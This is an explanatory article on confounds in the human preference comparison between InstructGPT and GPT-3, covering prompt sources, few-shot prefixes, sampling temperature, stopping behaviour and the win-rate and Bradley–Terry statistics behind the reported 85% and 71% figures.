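# Confounds in human preference comparisons between instruction-tuned and base language models

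## What did labelers compare when they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3?

In a human preference comparison, people read two or more language model answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Researchers use these comparisons to judge whether further training has improved a model. They usually report a win rate, the share of comparisons in which people prefer one model's answer to the other's.

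The best-known comparison of this kind dates from early 2022. OpenAI had further trained GPT-3, its 2020 large language model, to carry out requests, and named the result InstructGPT. The smallest InstructGPT has 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), and the largest GPT-3 has 175 billion. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported that OpenAI's labelers, contractors paid to write and judge answers, still preferred the smaller model's output.

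How much we can infer about the two models from that result depends on the details of the comparison. The prompts came from particular customers, the researchers prompted GPT-3 in a particular way, the labelers worked under written rules, and the answers differed in length, layout and tone as well as in substance. Any of these could have helped InstructGPT for reasons that have little to do with what readers mean by "better".

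### From GPT-3 to InstructGPT

A base model, such as GPT-3, is a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. OpenAI's *davinci-002* page, which covers a later replacement for the original GPT-3 base models, describes GPT base models as able to generate language or code but not trained to follow instructions. A base model that receives a question continues it as it would any document, so it may produce an answer or another question.

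An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to carry out requests, using demonstrations, human preferences or both. OpenAI used both for InstructGPT, starting with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate answers that people have written. Labelers wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts, most of which they had also written, and the researchers trained GPT-3 on these prompts and answers.

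The next step was to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number estimating how much a labeler would like the answer. Labelers ranked four to nine model outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers without ties yields 36 pairs, so there were far more comparisons than prompts. Training raised the score of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the other.

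In the last stage, the tuned model answered some 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the tuned model toward higher scores. Ouyang and colleagues penalized drift from the SFT model, because optimizing too hard for the score produces answers that the reward model overrates. They also mixed in some of GPT-3's original training text, since performance on several standard language tests had dropped without it. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its use has since spread beyond OpenAI, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls it an important tool for deploying the latest systems.

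The final InstructGPT model had learned to produce outputs that a group of about 40 contractors tended to rank highly, and the same group carried out the main evaluations.

### What a labeler saw

Labelers first saw a prompt, such as a news article to summarize, with one model's answer. They rated the answer's overall quality from 1 to 7, then answered yes-or-no questions about it, including whether it failed to follow the correct instruction, would be inappropriate coming from a customer assistant, contained violent content, gave harmful advice, or expressed a moral judgment. After rating each answer separately, they saw all the answers together and ranked them from best to worst. OpenAI encouraged ties between answers that seemed about equally good. To save money, the researchers had only one contractor label most comparisons.

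The labelers compared single replies. They did not hold a conversation with either model, reword a prompt after a bad answer, or use the output. Customers had written the prompts, so the labelers had to infer what each customer wanted from the text alone, without seeing how the customer would use the answer.

The test set held 3,196 prompts, half of them no longer than 49 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). All came from customers whose prompts the researchers had kept out of training. Each customer contributed 1.81 prompts on average, so the test covered roughly 1,770 customers. The prompts used to validate the reward model averaged about 28 per customer. The test set's breadth is a strength of the study, but the customers had written these prompts for earlier InstructGPT models, not for GPT-3.

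### The headline results

When labelers compared outputs from the largest (175B) versions of InstructGPT and GPT-3, they preferred InstructGPT's 85 ± 3% of the time. That figure fell to 71 ± 4% when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prefix, a set of example exchanges placed before the prompt to show the model what kind of answer is wanted.

The margins are 95% confidence intervals, and they are wider than 3,196 independent comparisons would give (about ±1.2 points at a win rate of 85%). They correspond to about 500 independent comparisons, so the direct match-ups probably covered only part of the test set, unless the researchers widened the intervals for some other reason. The intervals account only for random sampling error, so they would be just as narrow if the prompts or the rules favored one model and skewed the estimate.

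The evidence for the famous result about the 1.3B model is less direct. Ouyang and colleagues state that labelers preferred its outputs to those of 175B GPT-3, but they report no head-to-head percentage. Their main figures show how often each model beat the 175B SFT model, and the 1.3B InstructGPT did so more often than 175B GPT-3. They chose this opponent because its performance was "near the middle of the pack". This makes sense, because the good models would all have beaten the weakest model nearly 100% of the time and been hard to tell apart. But readers have to infer how two models compare with each other from how each did against a third.

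### Win rates, log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model

Written out, the win rate of model A over model B is

W(A, B) = E[ μ(x, a, b) ]

where x is a prompt, a and b are the answers that A and B produce for it, μ(x, a, b) is the probability that the judge prefers a to b, and E stands for the average over prompts and answers. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, build the definition from four ingredients: a population of prompts, a first source of answers, a second source of answers, and a rule by which somebody prefers one answer to another. Whoever runs the test picks the prompts and the two models. The preferences come from the setting in which people give them, and nobody can specify those directly.

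A win rate therefore depends on all four ingredients. "InstructGPT wins 85% of the time" describes how a certain team of contractors compared two models, under certain settings, on certain OpenAI customers' prompts. Changing any of these can change the number, even if the models' weights stay the same. Zhang and Ranganath also prove that any measure which respects both the preferences and how often each prompt and answer occurs must be some form of win rate. This is a good argument for using win rates to measure preference, but it doesn't show that preference tracks accuracy, usefulness, or anything else.

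Effects are easier to compare in log-odds than in percentages, because ten percentage points mean different things at different places on the scale. The log-odds of a win rate p is ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses, so an even match (50%) has log-odds of 0. InstructGPT's win rates of 85% and 71% have log-odds of 1.73 and 0.90. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while going from 85% to 95% adds 1.21, about three times as much.

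The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, puts this scale to use. It gives every competitor one score, s, and assumes that the chance of a win depends only on the difference between two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

The difference in scores is then the log-odds of the win rate, so the log-odds add along a chain of comparisons. In Zhang and Ranganath's example, A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. The log-odds are 0.41 and 0.85, which sum to 1.25, or a 77.8% chance that A beats C. InstructGPT's reward model uses the same formula to compare individual answers instead of whole models.

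Real preferences need not satisfy this assumption, and the win rate doesn't depend on it, as the derivation in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) makes explicit. Preferences can even be cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists this among the known problems with preference data, along with the reduction of a judgment with many dimensions to one number.

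The InstructGPT results allow a rough check of the Bradley–Terry model. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on T0 and FLAN, two collections of academic language tasks, and compared these models with the same SFT baseline that InstructGPT was compared with. InstructGPT won 73.4% of its comparisons with the baseline, the T0 model 26.8% and the FLAN model 29.8%. Bradley–Terry predicts from these figures how often InstructGPT should beat each of the other two models, and the predictions can be checked because labelers also compared InstructGPT with each of them directly.

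| Match-up | Bradley–Terry prediction | Labelers' actual preference |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT against the T0 model | 88% | 79 ± 4% |
| InstructGPT against the FLAN model | 87% | 78 ± 4% |

The predicted winner is correct both times, but the predicted win rate is about nine points too high. Moving every input to the end of its interval that would shrink the gap does not close it. Averaging may be one cause, since the formula could hold for each prompt and still fail for win rates pooled over thousands of different prompts. Ties may also contribute, since the researchers dropped them when training the reward model but don't say how they counted them in the win rates. The chart against the SFT opponent is therefore decent evidence that labelers preferred the 1.3B model to 175B GPT-3, but poor evidence of the margin. Estimates from sums in log-odds can also be off by several points.

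### The same feature can be an effect or a confound

A confound is a difference between the two sides of a comparison that affects the result but is not what the claim is about. Whether a difference is a confound therefore depends on the claim, and people have used InstructGPT's win rate to support at least three different claims.

The most modest claim is that a customer who sends a request to the tuned model, as delivered, gets a better answer than one who sends the same request to GPT-3. This is close to what the labelers judged, and it was the practical question for OpenAI, which made the InstructGPT models the default on its API. The match is slightly loose because customers received versions trained with a "similar but slightly different" method, according to a footnote in OpenAI's release announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022).

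The first claim in OpenAI's announcement is that the new models are "much better at following user intentions than GPT‑3". The yes-or-no labels measure this more directly than the rankings do, and are consistent with it. Labelers less often marked the tuned models' answers as failing to attempt the correct instruction, and more often marked them as respecting explicit constraints such as a limit of two paragraphs.

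The standard test results in the InstructGPT paper are evidence against the idea that labelers preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3, which has over 100 times as many parameters, because the smaller model knew more or could do more. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, the 1.3B InstructGPT chose the right ending 55% of the time without examples, compared with 78% for GPT-3. On DROP, a reading test that involves some arithmetic, the small model scored 14.7 and GPT-3 scored 27.5. OpenAI did not argue that the tuned model was more capable. It suggested that the training "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users found hard to bring out by prompting, and pointed out that this training used less than 2% of the compute and data of the original training.

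OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* opens with a sample prompt that asks for the moon landing to be explained to a six-year-old in a few sentences. InstructGPT starts explaining that people went to the moon. GPT-3 returns four more requests of the same sort, asking for explanations of gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution.

GPT-3 should lose this comparison if the win rate is used to support a claim about usefulness. The customer wanted an explanation and would have received a worksheet by choosing GPT-3, so this failure is part of the effect that the win rate should capture.

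For the capability claim, the same loss is a confound. It shows what kind of document GPT-3 was continuing, but it is almost no evidence about whether GPT-3 can explain the moon landing. More requests are quite a plausible continuation, since lists of exercises look like that. In another sample, GPT-3 was asked what a certain list does in a short program and produced only four multiple-choice options, yet Ouyang and colleagues note that it does answer this question about 50% of the time. Its understanding of the code was the same when it wrote a quiz instead. The researchers similarly warn that other samples in the paper "do not fully reflect GPT-3's ability to answer questions", because nobody had prompted the model into a question-answering mode.

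The intent claim is harder to settle. If following intent includes recognizing a bare request as a request, the worksheet counts against GPT-3. But one could reply that people convey their intent to a base model by writing a document whose natural continuation is the answer, and that a bare request leaves out the signal that GPT-3's training prepared it to use. Ouyang and colleagues' definition of helpfulness gives this reply some support, because it includes inferring what the user wants from worked examples or a question-and-answer format, as well as following instructions. By that definition, a test made up mostly of bare instructions covers only part of following intent.

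In the moon-landing case, training replaced GPT-3's habit of continuing a prompt with a habit of answering it, and customers benefited through that change. A feature that training changes, and through which it produces part of its real benefit, is called a mediator. Mediators make it hard to correct a win rate. If researchers threw out every comparison in which GPT-3 had replied to a request with more requests, the win rate over the rest would probably be a fairer guide to capability. But it would understate how much better off customers were with InstructGPT, because the correction would have removed one of the main things they gained. Answer length poses the same problem less obviously. A longer answer may win because it contains a step the reader needed, which is a real benefit, or because labelers mistake length for effort, which makes length a confound for all three claims. A statistical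 adjustment that sets both answers to equal length removes both effects.

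## Were the test prompts written for the winning model?

OpenAI's customers typed the test prompts into the Playground, a web page where they could try out the company's models. They had selected a predecessor of the winning model, an early InstructGPT that OpenAI had trained on demonstrations alone and deployed in January 2021.

### From the Playground to the test set

The first InstructGPT had to be trained on instructions, but customers seldom sent any to GPT-3, so Ouyang and colleagues had labelers write them. Some were arbitrary tasks, some came with worked examples, and others were based on the uses people had described when they applied for access to OpenAI's models. Once customers had the resulting model, their prompts gradually replaced the labelers'. Customers wrote about 11% of the prompts in the supervised fine-tuning data, 80% in the reward model's data, and all of them in the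 final reinforcement learning stage.

The researchers kept the test customers' prompts out of training, removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, and took no more than about 200 from any one customer. InstructGPT's win therefore can't be due to training on an earlier draft of a test prompt by the same person.

But new customers brought the same kind of prompt. For most of the project, customers came from a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees, which biased the group toward the company's own networks. They had also chosen to try a model that follows instructions, presumably for tasks they thought it could handle. A customer whose task already worked well on GPT-3 had less reason to switch. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that these prompts probably "disadvantage the GPT-3 baselines" because customers designed them for InstructGPT models.

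### How customers fit their prompts to a model

This disadvantage can arise through trial and error. A customer who gets a useless reply rewords the prompt and keeps whatever wording works. A plain request usually works on an instruction-tuned model, so the customer has little reason to write anything more elaborate. The same request may fail on a base model, as in the moon-landing example, so the customer learns to write the beginning of a document that would continue with the answer.

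Ouyang and colleagues give invented but realistic examples of the prompts that each kind of model received.

| Task | In the style of prompts to InstructGPT | In the style of prompts to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | "What are 10 science fiction books I should read next?" | The heading "indie movie ideas" with two ideas below it, as the start of a list |
| Summarizing | "Summarize this for a second-grade student", then the text | "My second grader asked me what this passage means", then the passage, then "I rephrased it for him in plain terms" |
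| Fiction | A request for a short story about a bear that befriends a seal at the beach | The opening of a story, which breaks off at "He hadn't even begun to" |

To get a summary, the GPT-3 customer pretends in the prompt that a child has asked about a passage and a parent has already put it in simpler words, so the simpler version is the most likely text to come next. The InstructGPT customer just asks for a summary, and the request contains no cue for a base model that a summary follows.

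The two populations overlap somewhat. One sample prompt, which opens a conversation with a friendly AI assistant, appears in both lists almost word for word. The GPT-3 list has a few bare questions, and the InstructGPT list has an unfinished sentence about a man who goes to the market every day. Labelers classed 15.5% of the prompts in the reward model's training data as continuation-style. Both populations mix the two styles, in different proportions, so swapping one for the other changes the test less than the table might suggest.

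A mismatch in a prompt's surface form can lower a base model's score even when the model has learned the answer. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) describes a test that gave a small Spanish model science questions in Spanish, but with the English labels "Question" and "Answer". The English labels made the first tokens of the answer much less probable but barely affected the later ones. Switching to Spanish labels narrowed the gap in one model comparison from 5.3 percentage points to 4.0. The mismatch mainly affected the step from prompt to answer, which is also where GPT-3 goes wrong when it responds to a request with more requests.

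### The test on GPT-3's own prompts

To deal with this problem, Ouyang and colleagues repeated the evaluation on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 models. Two groups judged the answers: the labelers who had produced the training data, and held-out labelers who had produced none of it. The two sets of prompts and two groups of labelers gave four sets of results, each again using the 175B SFT model as the baseline.

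"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" reports that the results "do not change significantly" on GPT-3's prompts, although the InstructGPT models did slightly worse at the larger sizes. The held-out labelers agreed with the training labelers that every InstructGPT model was far better than the GPT-3 baselines. The simplest version of the objection, that instruction phrasing alone produced the win, therefore fails. If it were true, GPT-3 should have roughly matched InstructGPT on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

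The size of InstructGPT's lead is harder to pin down. Suppose that its lead over GPT-3 in log-odds would be d on neutral prompts, and that a model gains h when customers have written the prompts for it. The lead is then

L₁ = d + h on prompts for InstructGPT

L₂ = d − h on prompts for GPT-3

and the average of the two is d. The 85% win rate of the 175B InstructGPT gives L₁ = 1.73. If its win rate on GPT-3's prompts had been 75%, to pick a figure for illustration, L₂ would be 1.10 and d would be 1.42, which corresponds to a win rate of 80%. The researchers give no head-to-head percentage for GPT-3's prompts, so we can't do this sum with real numbers.

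Win rates against the SFT model are an imperfect substitute, because the SFT model is itself instruction-tuned. If GPT-3-style prompts hurt InstructGPT and the SFT model equally, InstructGPT's win rate against the SFT model would not change. Only GPT-3's win rate against the SFT model would, rising by 2h in log-odds. The slight drop for the larger InstructGPT models is therefore a loss relative to another tuned model, and would be in addition to any loss both had relative to GPT-3. The drop also affects the model size for which the researchers report the 85%.

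Small changes could have gone unnoticed too. InstructGPT's win rate against the SFT model on its own kind of prompts has a margin of error of ±2 points. If the margin on GPT-3's prompts was similar, a shift of nearly three points would not have counted as significant.

It's also possible that GPT-3 didn't enjoy a full home advantage. The researchers took prompts only from the Playground, where customers experiment, and so they probably caught many customers partway through their trial and error. Prompts from finished products might have suited GPT-3 better, because a developer would have had time to work on them. (The researchers left those out because it was easier to get informed consent in the Playground.)

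Some of the GPT-3 prompts also have no clear task. One sample is the same line about playing Call of Duty, written four times. A base model can continue the list, but a labeler can't know whether the customer wanted that. Labelers had instructions to skip prompts whose task was very unclear. If they skipped prompts like this one, the remaining prompts would have looked more like instructions than GPT-3's actual traffic did. For the prompts they kept, labelers had to infer what each customer intended.

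The researchers left GPT-3 with the few-shot prefix out of this test because they thought customers had already designed the prompts to work well for GPT-3. This is reasonable for a prompt that contains its own worked examples, but less so for "Who was the best human who ever lived?", which is also among the GPT-3 samples. The researchers therefore made the comparison with the better-prompted GPT-3 only on prompts that customers had written for InstructGPT.

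The same study also tested the models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. Its creators chose some of the questions because GPT-3 answered them badly. When Ouyang and colleagues counted only the other questions, the tuned models' advantage in truthful and informative answers shrank by a couple of percentage points, so the choice of questions had exaggerated the advantage but not created it.

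### How far the source of a prompt can move a comparison

In both of OpenAI's tests, the two models received the same prompt. But customers who switch models usually rewrite their prompts to suit the new one, so the practical way to compare models is to give each one prompts that people wrote for it with the same goal in mind.

In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment like this with image generators. They gave each of 1,893 participants one of 15 target images and at least ten attempts to reproduce it by writing prompts. Participants used OpenAI's DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 silently rewrote their prompts. They were assigned a model at random and not told which one they had. The top fifth of participants received a bonus. To score a prompt, the researchers generated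 ten images from it and averaged their similarity to the target, as measured by a neural network called CLIP.

People using the unaltered DALL-E 3 produced images closer to the target than people using DALL-E 2, by 0.0164 on the similarity scale, or about 0.19 standard deviations. Their prompts were also 24% longer. To separate the model's effect from that of the prompts, Jahani and colleagues fed the DALL-E 2 users' prompts to DALL-E 3. The same prompts scored 0.0084 higher than they had with DALL-E 2, which is 51% of the total gain. The researchers attribute the other 49% to people adapting their prompts to the newer model.

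They also ran the DALL-E 3 users' prompts on DALL-E 2, where the prompts did no better than those written by DALL-E 2's own users (a difference of 0.0020, p = 0.56). The measured gap between the models therefore depends a good deal on whose prompts the researcher uses. DALL-E 3 led by 0.0084 on the DALL-E 2 users' prompts and by at least 0.014, about 1.7 times as much, on the DALL-E 3 users' prompts.

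The image experiment is only an analogy for the InstructGPT case. The new prompts did not measurably worsen DALL-E 2's results, though the newer model benefited more from them, whereas GPT-3 could fail to treat an instruction as a request at all. The experiment also covered a single upgrade and measured resemblance to a target rather than anyone's preference, and Jahani and colleagues say that more research is needed on text. Image prompts can also work well across models. In *PromptEvolver* (2026), prompts that an automatic search had developed on one image generator kept their advantage over baseline prompts on two others.

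In the third group of the DALL-E experiment, GPT-4 rewrote the participants' prompts. This removed 58% of the benefit of DALL-E 3, often because GPT-4 added details that the participant had not asked for. A researcher who tried to fix a mismatch by having a language model translate InstructGPT prompts into GPT-3's style would need to check that each translation kept the original request.

*PMPO* (2025) provides closer evidence, from text. It used an automatic method to find the prompt that worked best on one language model, then gave that prompt to others. The task was Navigate, a set of 250 questions about whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. The table shows how two of the models did with each prompt.

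| Model that supplied the prompt | LLaMA 3.1 8B | DeepSeek 1.5B | LLaMA's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 70.8% | 61.2% | 9.6 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 79.2% | 77.2% | 2.0 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 80.0% | 70.0% | 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 85.2% | 64.0% | 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 86.0% | 58.4% | 27.6 |

LLaMA came out ahead every time, by between 2 and almost 28 points. On 250 questions, a 2-point lead could easily be noise, but a 28-point lead could not. LLaMA did better with the prompts from both larger Qwen models than with its own, which contradicts the conclusion in *PMPO* that prompts consistently work best on the model they came from. DeepSeek does fit that conclusion, since it lost 19 points when it received the largest model's prompt instead of its own.

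With more recent models, too, a prompt that works well for one model often helps another but sometimes hurts it. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) reports 49 pairings in which a model attempted chess puzzles using the best prompt found for a different model. Accuracy was higher than with the baseline prompt in 31 pairings, lower in 16 and the same in two. One weaker model's prompt raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.49% to 17.59%.

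These text experiments count correct answers, and none of them compares a base model with its own tuned version. Still, they suggest that replicating a comparison with a single set of prompts is a risky way to estimate the size of a lead. For InstructGPT, the ranking of the models seems much more secure than the 85% figure.

### Training on the customers' kinds of task

A prompt population determines which tasks come up as well as how people phrase them. Even if every InstructGPT test prompt had been phrased ideally for GPT-3, InstructGPT would still have had the advantage of training on the kinds of task that OpenAI's customers wanted done.

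Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with FLAN and T0 models, which they had trained on about a million academic examples each, all with written instructions. InstructGPT won nearly 80% of the time against either. All three models started from the same GPT-3 and were trained on instructions, so neither GPT-3's underlying ability nor its habit of continuing a document can explain very well why FLAN and T0 lost.

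Ouyang and colleagues point to the tasks instead. Open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57% of the customers' prompts, and classification and question answering only about 18%. Academic collections favor classification and question answering, because a program can grade a classification or a short answer much more easily than a story. The researchers also suspect that these collections are less varied than what real users type. Too little training is a less likely explanation, because the FLAN model's reward scores leveled off after about 400,000 examples, and for each collection the researchers used the version of the model that scored highest with InstructGPT's own reward model.

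InstructGPT had also gone through RLHF, which the FLAN and T0 models had not. The SFT model is a closer match because it had trained only on demonstrations, and it still beat both FLAN and T0 at least 70% of the time. Labelers had written most of its training prompts, so its win did not come mainly from practice on customers' wording. It had learned from answers that OpenAI's labelers wrote, on tasks that OpenAI had chosen partly with its customers in mind. The answers and the choice of tasks may both have helped, and we can't separate their effects with this comparison.

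GPT-3 with the few-shot prefix lost to InstructGPT 71% of the time, somewhat less often than the FLAN and T0 models did. On the 1-to-7 quality scale, the three scored about the same. For these customers' prompts, fine-tuning GPT-3 on a million academic examples helped no more than putting a few examples in front of the prompt.

OpenAI took the result as evidence that academic tasks don't fully represent how people use deployed models. That seems right, and a customer with the usual mix of tasks did benefit from a model trained on that mix. But the result is weaker support for the broader claim that InstructGPT is better at following intent. A natural check would be to have labelers compare the same models on FLAN's and T0's tasks, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

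In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) measured more directly what a model gains by training on data from the test population. They studied Chatbot Arena, a public website where anyone can enter a prompt and vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Companies whose models frequently appear there also collect many of the prompts and votes. They estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the data, OpenAI 20.4%, and 83 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) a combined 29.7%.

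In a controlled experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of test prompts from the same website, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with no matching gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The rise in win rate is 1.18 in log-odds, close to InstructGPT's lead of 1.27 over the FLAN model. The two figures may well be close by coincidence, since the models differ and a language model judges ArenaHard. But the experiment shows that the choice of training data alone can produce an advantage of this size.

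Singh and colleagues call this overfitting to the Arena. Several of them work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena and so has a stake in the matter. A more charitable reading is that the model became better at what Arena's visitors want, such as writing letters, and that a multiple-choice test would miss this improvement. Testing the model on a third population of prompts, such as another company's traffic, could help distinguish the two readings. The model should keep most of its lead there if it has improved in general, but lose much of it if it has learned the habits of one website's visitors.

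### Finishing sentences instead of following instructions

The InstructGPT study includes one human evaluation on a task much closer to GPT-3's original training. Three 175B models (GPT-3, the SFT model and InstructGPT) continued 1,729 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection that includes many offensive openings. Each model did this both with and without an added instruction to be polite and respectful. Labelers rated how toxic each continuation was and how naturally it followed from the opening, then ranked the three models' continuations by how respectful, plausible and non-toxic they were.

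Labelers liked the SFT model's output least of the three here, although on customers' prompts it had done better than GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had its prefix. Its continuations were the least toxic, and labelers were supposed to put toxicity first whenever all the continuations were plausible. Its last place therefore suggests that labelers often found its continuations implausible, and they did give it the lowest ratings for continuity.

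InstructGPT did better, but its lead over GPT-3 was probably much smaller than on customers' prompts. The study reports these win rates only in a chart whose axis labels stop at 60%, so a win rate near 85% would not have fit. InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when instructed to be respectful, and about equally toxic without that instruction.

This test was unusual because the researchers deliberately included far more toxic openings than a random sample would contain, and the labelers ranked the answers by a different standard from the one they used on customers' prompts. Ouyang and colleagues also suspect that the SFT model's answers were very short or degenerate, which would be a defect in that particular model rather than a general drawback of instruction tuning. Even so, the SFT model fell behind GPT-3 on sentence completion, although the same kind of training had put it ahead on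 customers' requests.

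## How well was GPT-3 prompted?

InstructGPT's win rate against GPT-3 fell from 85% to 71% when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prefix before the customer's prompt. The lower figure is a better guide to what GPT-3 could do, but it depends on the quality of the prefix and on other parts of elicitation (getting the best answers out of a model without changing its weights).

### A contest with four entries

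Ouyang and colleagues chose their prefix by holding a contest between two of the paper's authors, Ryan Lowe and Diogo Almeida. Each spent an hour experimenting with GPT-3 and came up with two prefixes. The researchers used the reward model to score GPT-3's answers to a set of validation prompts with each of the four prefixes, and kept the one with the highest score, which was one of Almeida's.

The footnote that describes the contest doesn't give the winning prefix, its length, or the scores of the other three. The scores would have helped show whether a better prefix was likely to be found. If all four did about equally well, two people working separately had probably found most of the improvement a prefix could give. If the winner was far ahead, another hour of work might have produced a better one.

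### What the prefix was worth

The fall in InstructGPT's lead, in log-odds, was

ln(0.85 / 0.15) − ln(0.71 / 0.29) = 1.735 − 0.895 = 0.84

which is 48% of the original lead. So one prefix removed about half the gap. In percentage points above an even match, the lead fell from 35 to 21, a drop of 40%.

The margins of error (±3 and ±4 points) make that estimate of one half quite uncertain. If the errors in the two win rates are independent, the reduction is 0.84 ± 0.31, and the prefix removed between 35% and 62% of the gap. The true range may be a bit narrower, because the two comparisons probably shared many prompts and InstructGPT answers.

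The subtraction also relies on the Bradley–Terry model. If the model held exactly, labelers would prefer GPT-3's answers with the prefix to its answers without it 70% of the time. The study doesn't report that comparison. In the earlier check with the T0 and FLAN models, adding log-odds predicted larger leads than the labelers' choices showed. If the same error applies here, labelers would prefer the answers with the prefix more than 70% of the time, and the prefix would add more than 0.84 to the log-odds.

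Customers who typed bare requests still got the full benefit of InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3. But the prefix matters a lot for claims about capability, because giving GPT-3 a few example exchanges recovered about half of what the training seemed to add. Ouyang and colleagues state that labelers still preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3 when GPT-3 had the prefix.

### Unequal effort

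Two hours is very little next to the roughly 13,000 demonstrations and 33,000 ranked prompts behind InstructGPT. The imbalance is still very large even though the first number somewhat overstates the variety of the demonstrations. Labelers often wrote one instruction with several worked examples, and the researchers turned it into several training items by choosing different subsets. The researchers also compared versions of InstructGPT trained at different learning rates and picked the final models by how highly people rated their answers, whereas they picked the prefix by its reward model score alone.

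The same prefix was also used for every task, from classifying tweets to writing rap lyrics. A shared prefix can conflict with a customer's prompt that has its own examples. One sample prompt introduces Marv, a chatbot that gives sarcastic answers, and includes two of them before asking when the first airplane flew. If the prefix contained earnest, helpful answers, GPT-3 would have been given two conflicting patterns and had to continue one of them. InstructGPT received only the customer's prompt, so it didn't have this conflict.

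Lack of space was probably not the problem. The models could handle about 2,000 tokens at a time, and three quarters of the test prompts had 127 tokens or fewer, so even a 1,000-token prefix would usually have left plenty of room for an answer.

GPT-3's prefix was chosen with one kind of help that an ordinary customer would not have had. The reward model was trained on the preferences of the same labelers who carried out the main evaluation, so the contest selected a prefix to suit their tastes. The reward model agreed with those labelers on only about 72% of pairs, but random mistakes largely average out over many prompts, and it only had to choose among four prefixes.

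Systematic mistakes by the reward model would not average out. Most of the answers in its training data came from the supervised models, so the data contained relatively few of the mistakes that base models make. InstructGPT also had much more opportunity to benefit from the reward model's scores. Its reinforcement learning ran for 256,000 episodes, each with a scored answer, while the search for a prefix gave GPT-3 four attempts. On balance, the comparison seems to have strongly favored InstructGPT.

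### How randomly to sample

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and a program then picks one. A setting called temperature, T, controls how often the program picks an unlikely token:

p_T(w) = p(w)^(1/T) / Σ_v p(v)^(1/T)

Here p(w) is the model's own probability for token w, and the sum runs over all tokens v. At a temperature of 1, the program uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability toward the most likely tokens. If one token is 90 times as likely as another at temperature 1, it is about 620 times as likely at 0.7. At temperature 0, the program always takes the most likely token. A single odd choice can spoil an answer, because the model continues from the text it has already produced.

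Ouyang and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 for GPT-3 and 1 for InstructGPT to generate the additional samples in an appendix to their paper. They explain that GPT-3 does poorly at high temperatures, and that the choice slightly disadvantages InstructGPT. They don't give a temperature when describing the human evaluation. Sampling probably inflated InstructGPT's win rate if both models ran at 1 in that evaluation, but not if GPT-3's ranked answers came from a setting that suited it.

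A later experiment shows how much this can matter. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested Mistral-7B-v0.2, a small open-weight base model, on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10. They set the temperature to 0 and penalized tokens that had already appeared. With no examples in the prompt, the base model scored 6.61 on the first turn. A prompt with rules and three worked examples raised the score only to 7.00. The developer's tuned version scored 8.06.

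The base model's score depended heavily on the temperature, while the tuned model did about equally well at every setting. Using the same temperature for both models may therefore put the base model at a disadvantage. Zhao and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning reshapes a model's probabilities so that even fairly random sampling gives good text. This would benefit a customer who doesn't want to adjust settings, but it is poor evidence that the tuned model knows more.

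A low temperature can also cause problems by making a model repeat itself. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) had language models continue human-written passages in English and Czech. They had to leave out some models' Czech output at temperature 0 because the models repeated one sentence or paragraph indefinitely. A good setting for a base model may need both a low temperature and a repetition penalty, and finding it takes some trial and error.

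### Answers that don't end

A language model stops generating when it produces a special end-of-text token. A tuned model has learned to produce this token at the end of an answer, but a base model has learned to produce it at the end of a document, and a document that contains a question and its answer may continue long after the answer.

One sample prompt in the InstructGPT paper is a question about why it is important to eat socks after meditating. GPT-3's output contains a related question and its answer, followed by another question and answer. Developers often set stopping rules for base models, and such a rule could cut the text off where the extra question begins. A labeler who sees the uncut text has to judge the extra material along with the answer.

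In another sample, the prompt was a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. InstructGPT started the story, but GPT-3 replied with three more writing assignments in French, one of them about a child whose imaginary friend lets him travel in time. A stopping rule would not have fixed this reply, because no part of it was a story. GPT-3 needed a better cue, such as a title or a first sentence.

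GPT-3 behaves differently when a prompt happens to contain a cue. One sample asks for an explanation of some code and ends with the word "Description:", and GPT-3 starts describing the code. In another, it answers three numbered questions about a news article in a numbered list, although its first answer is wrong.

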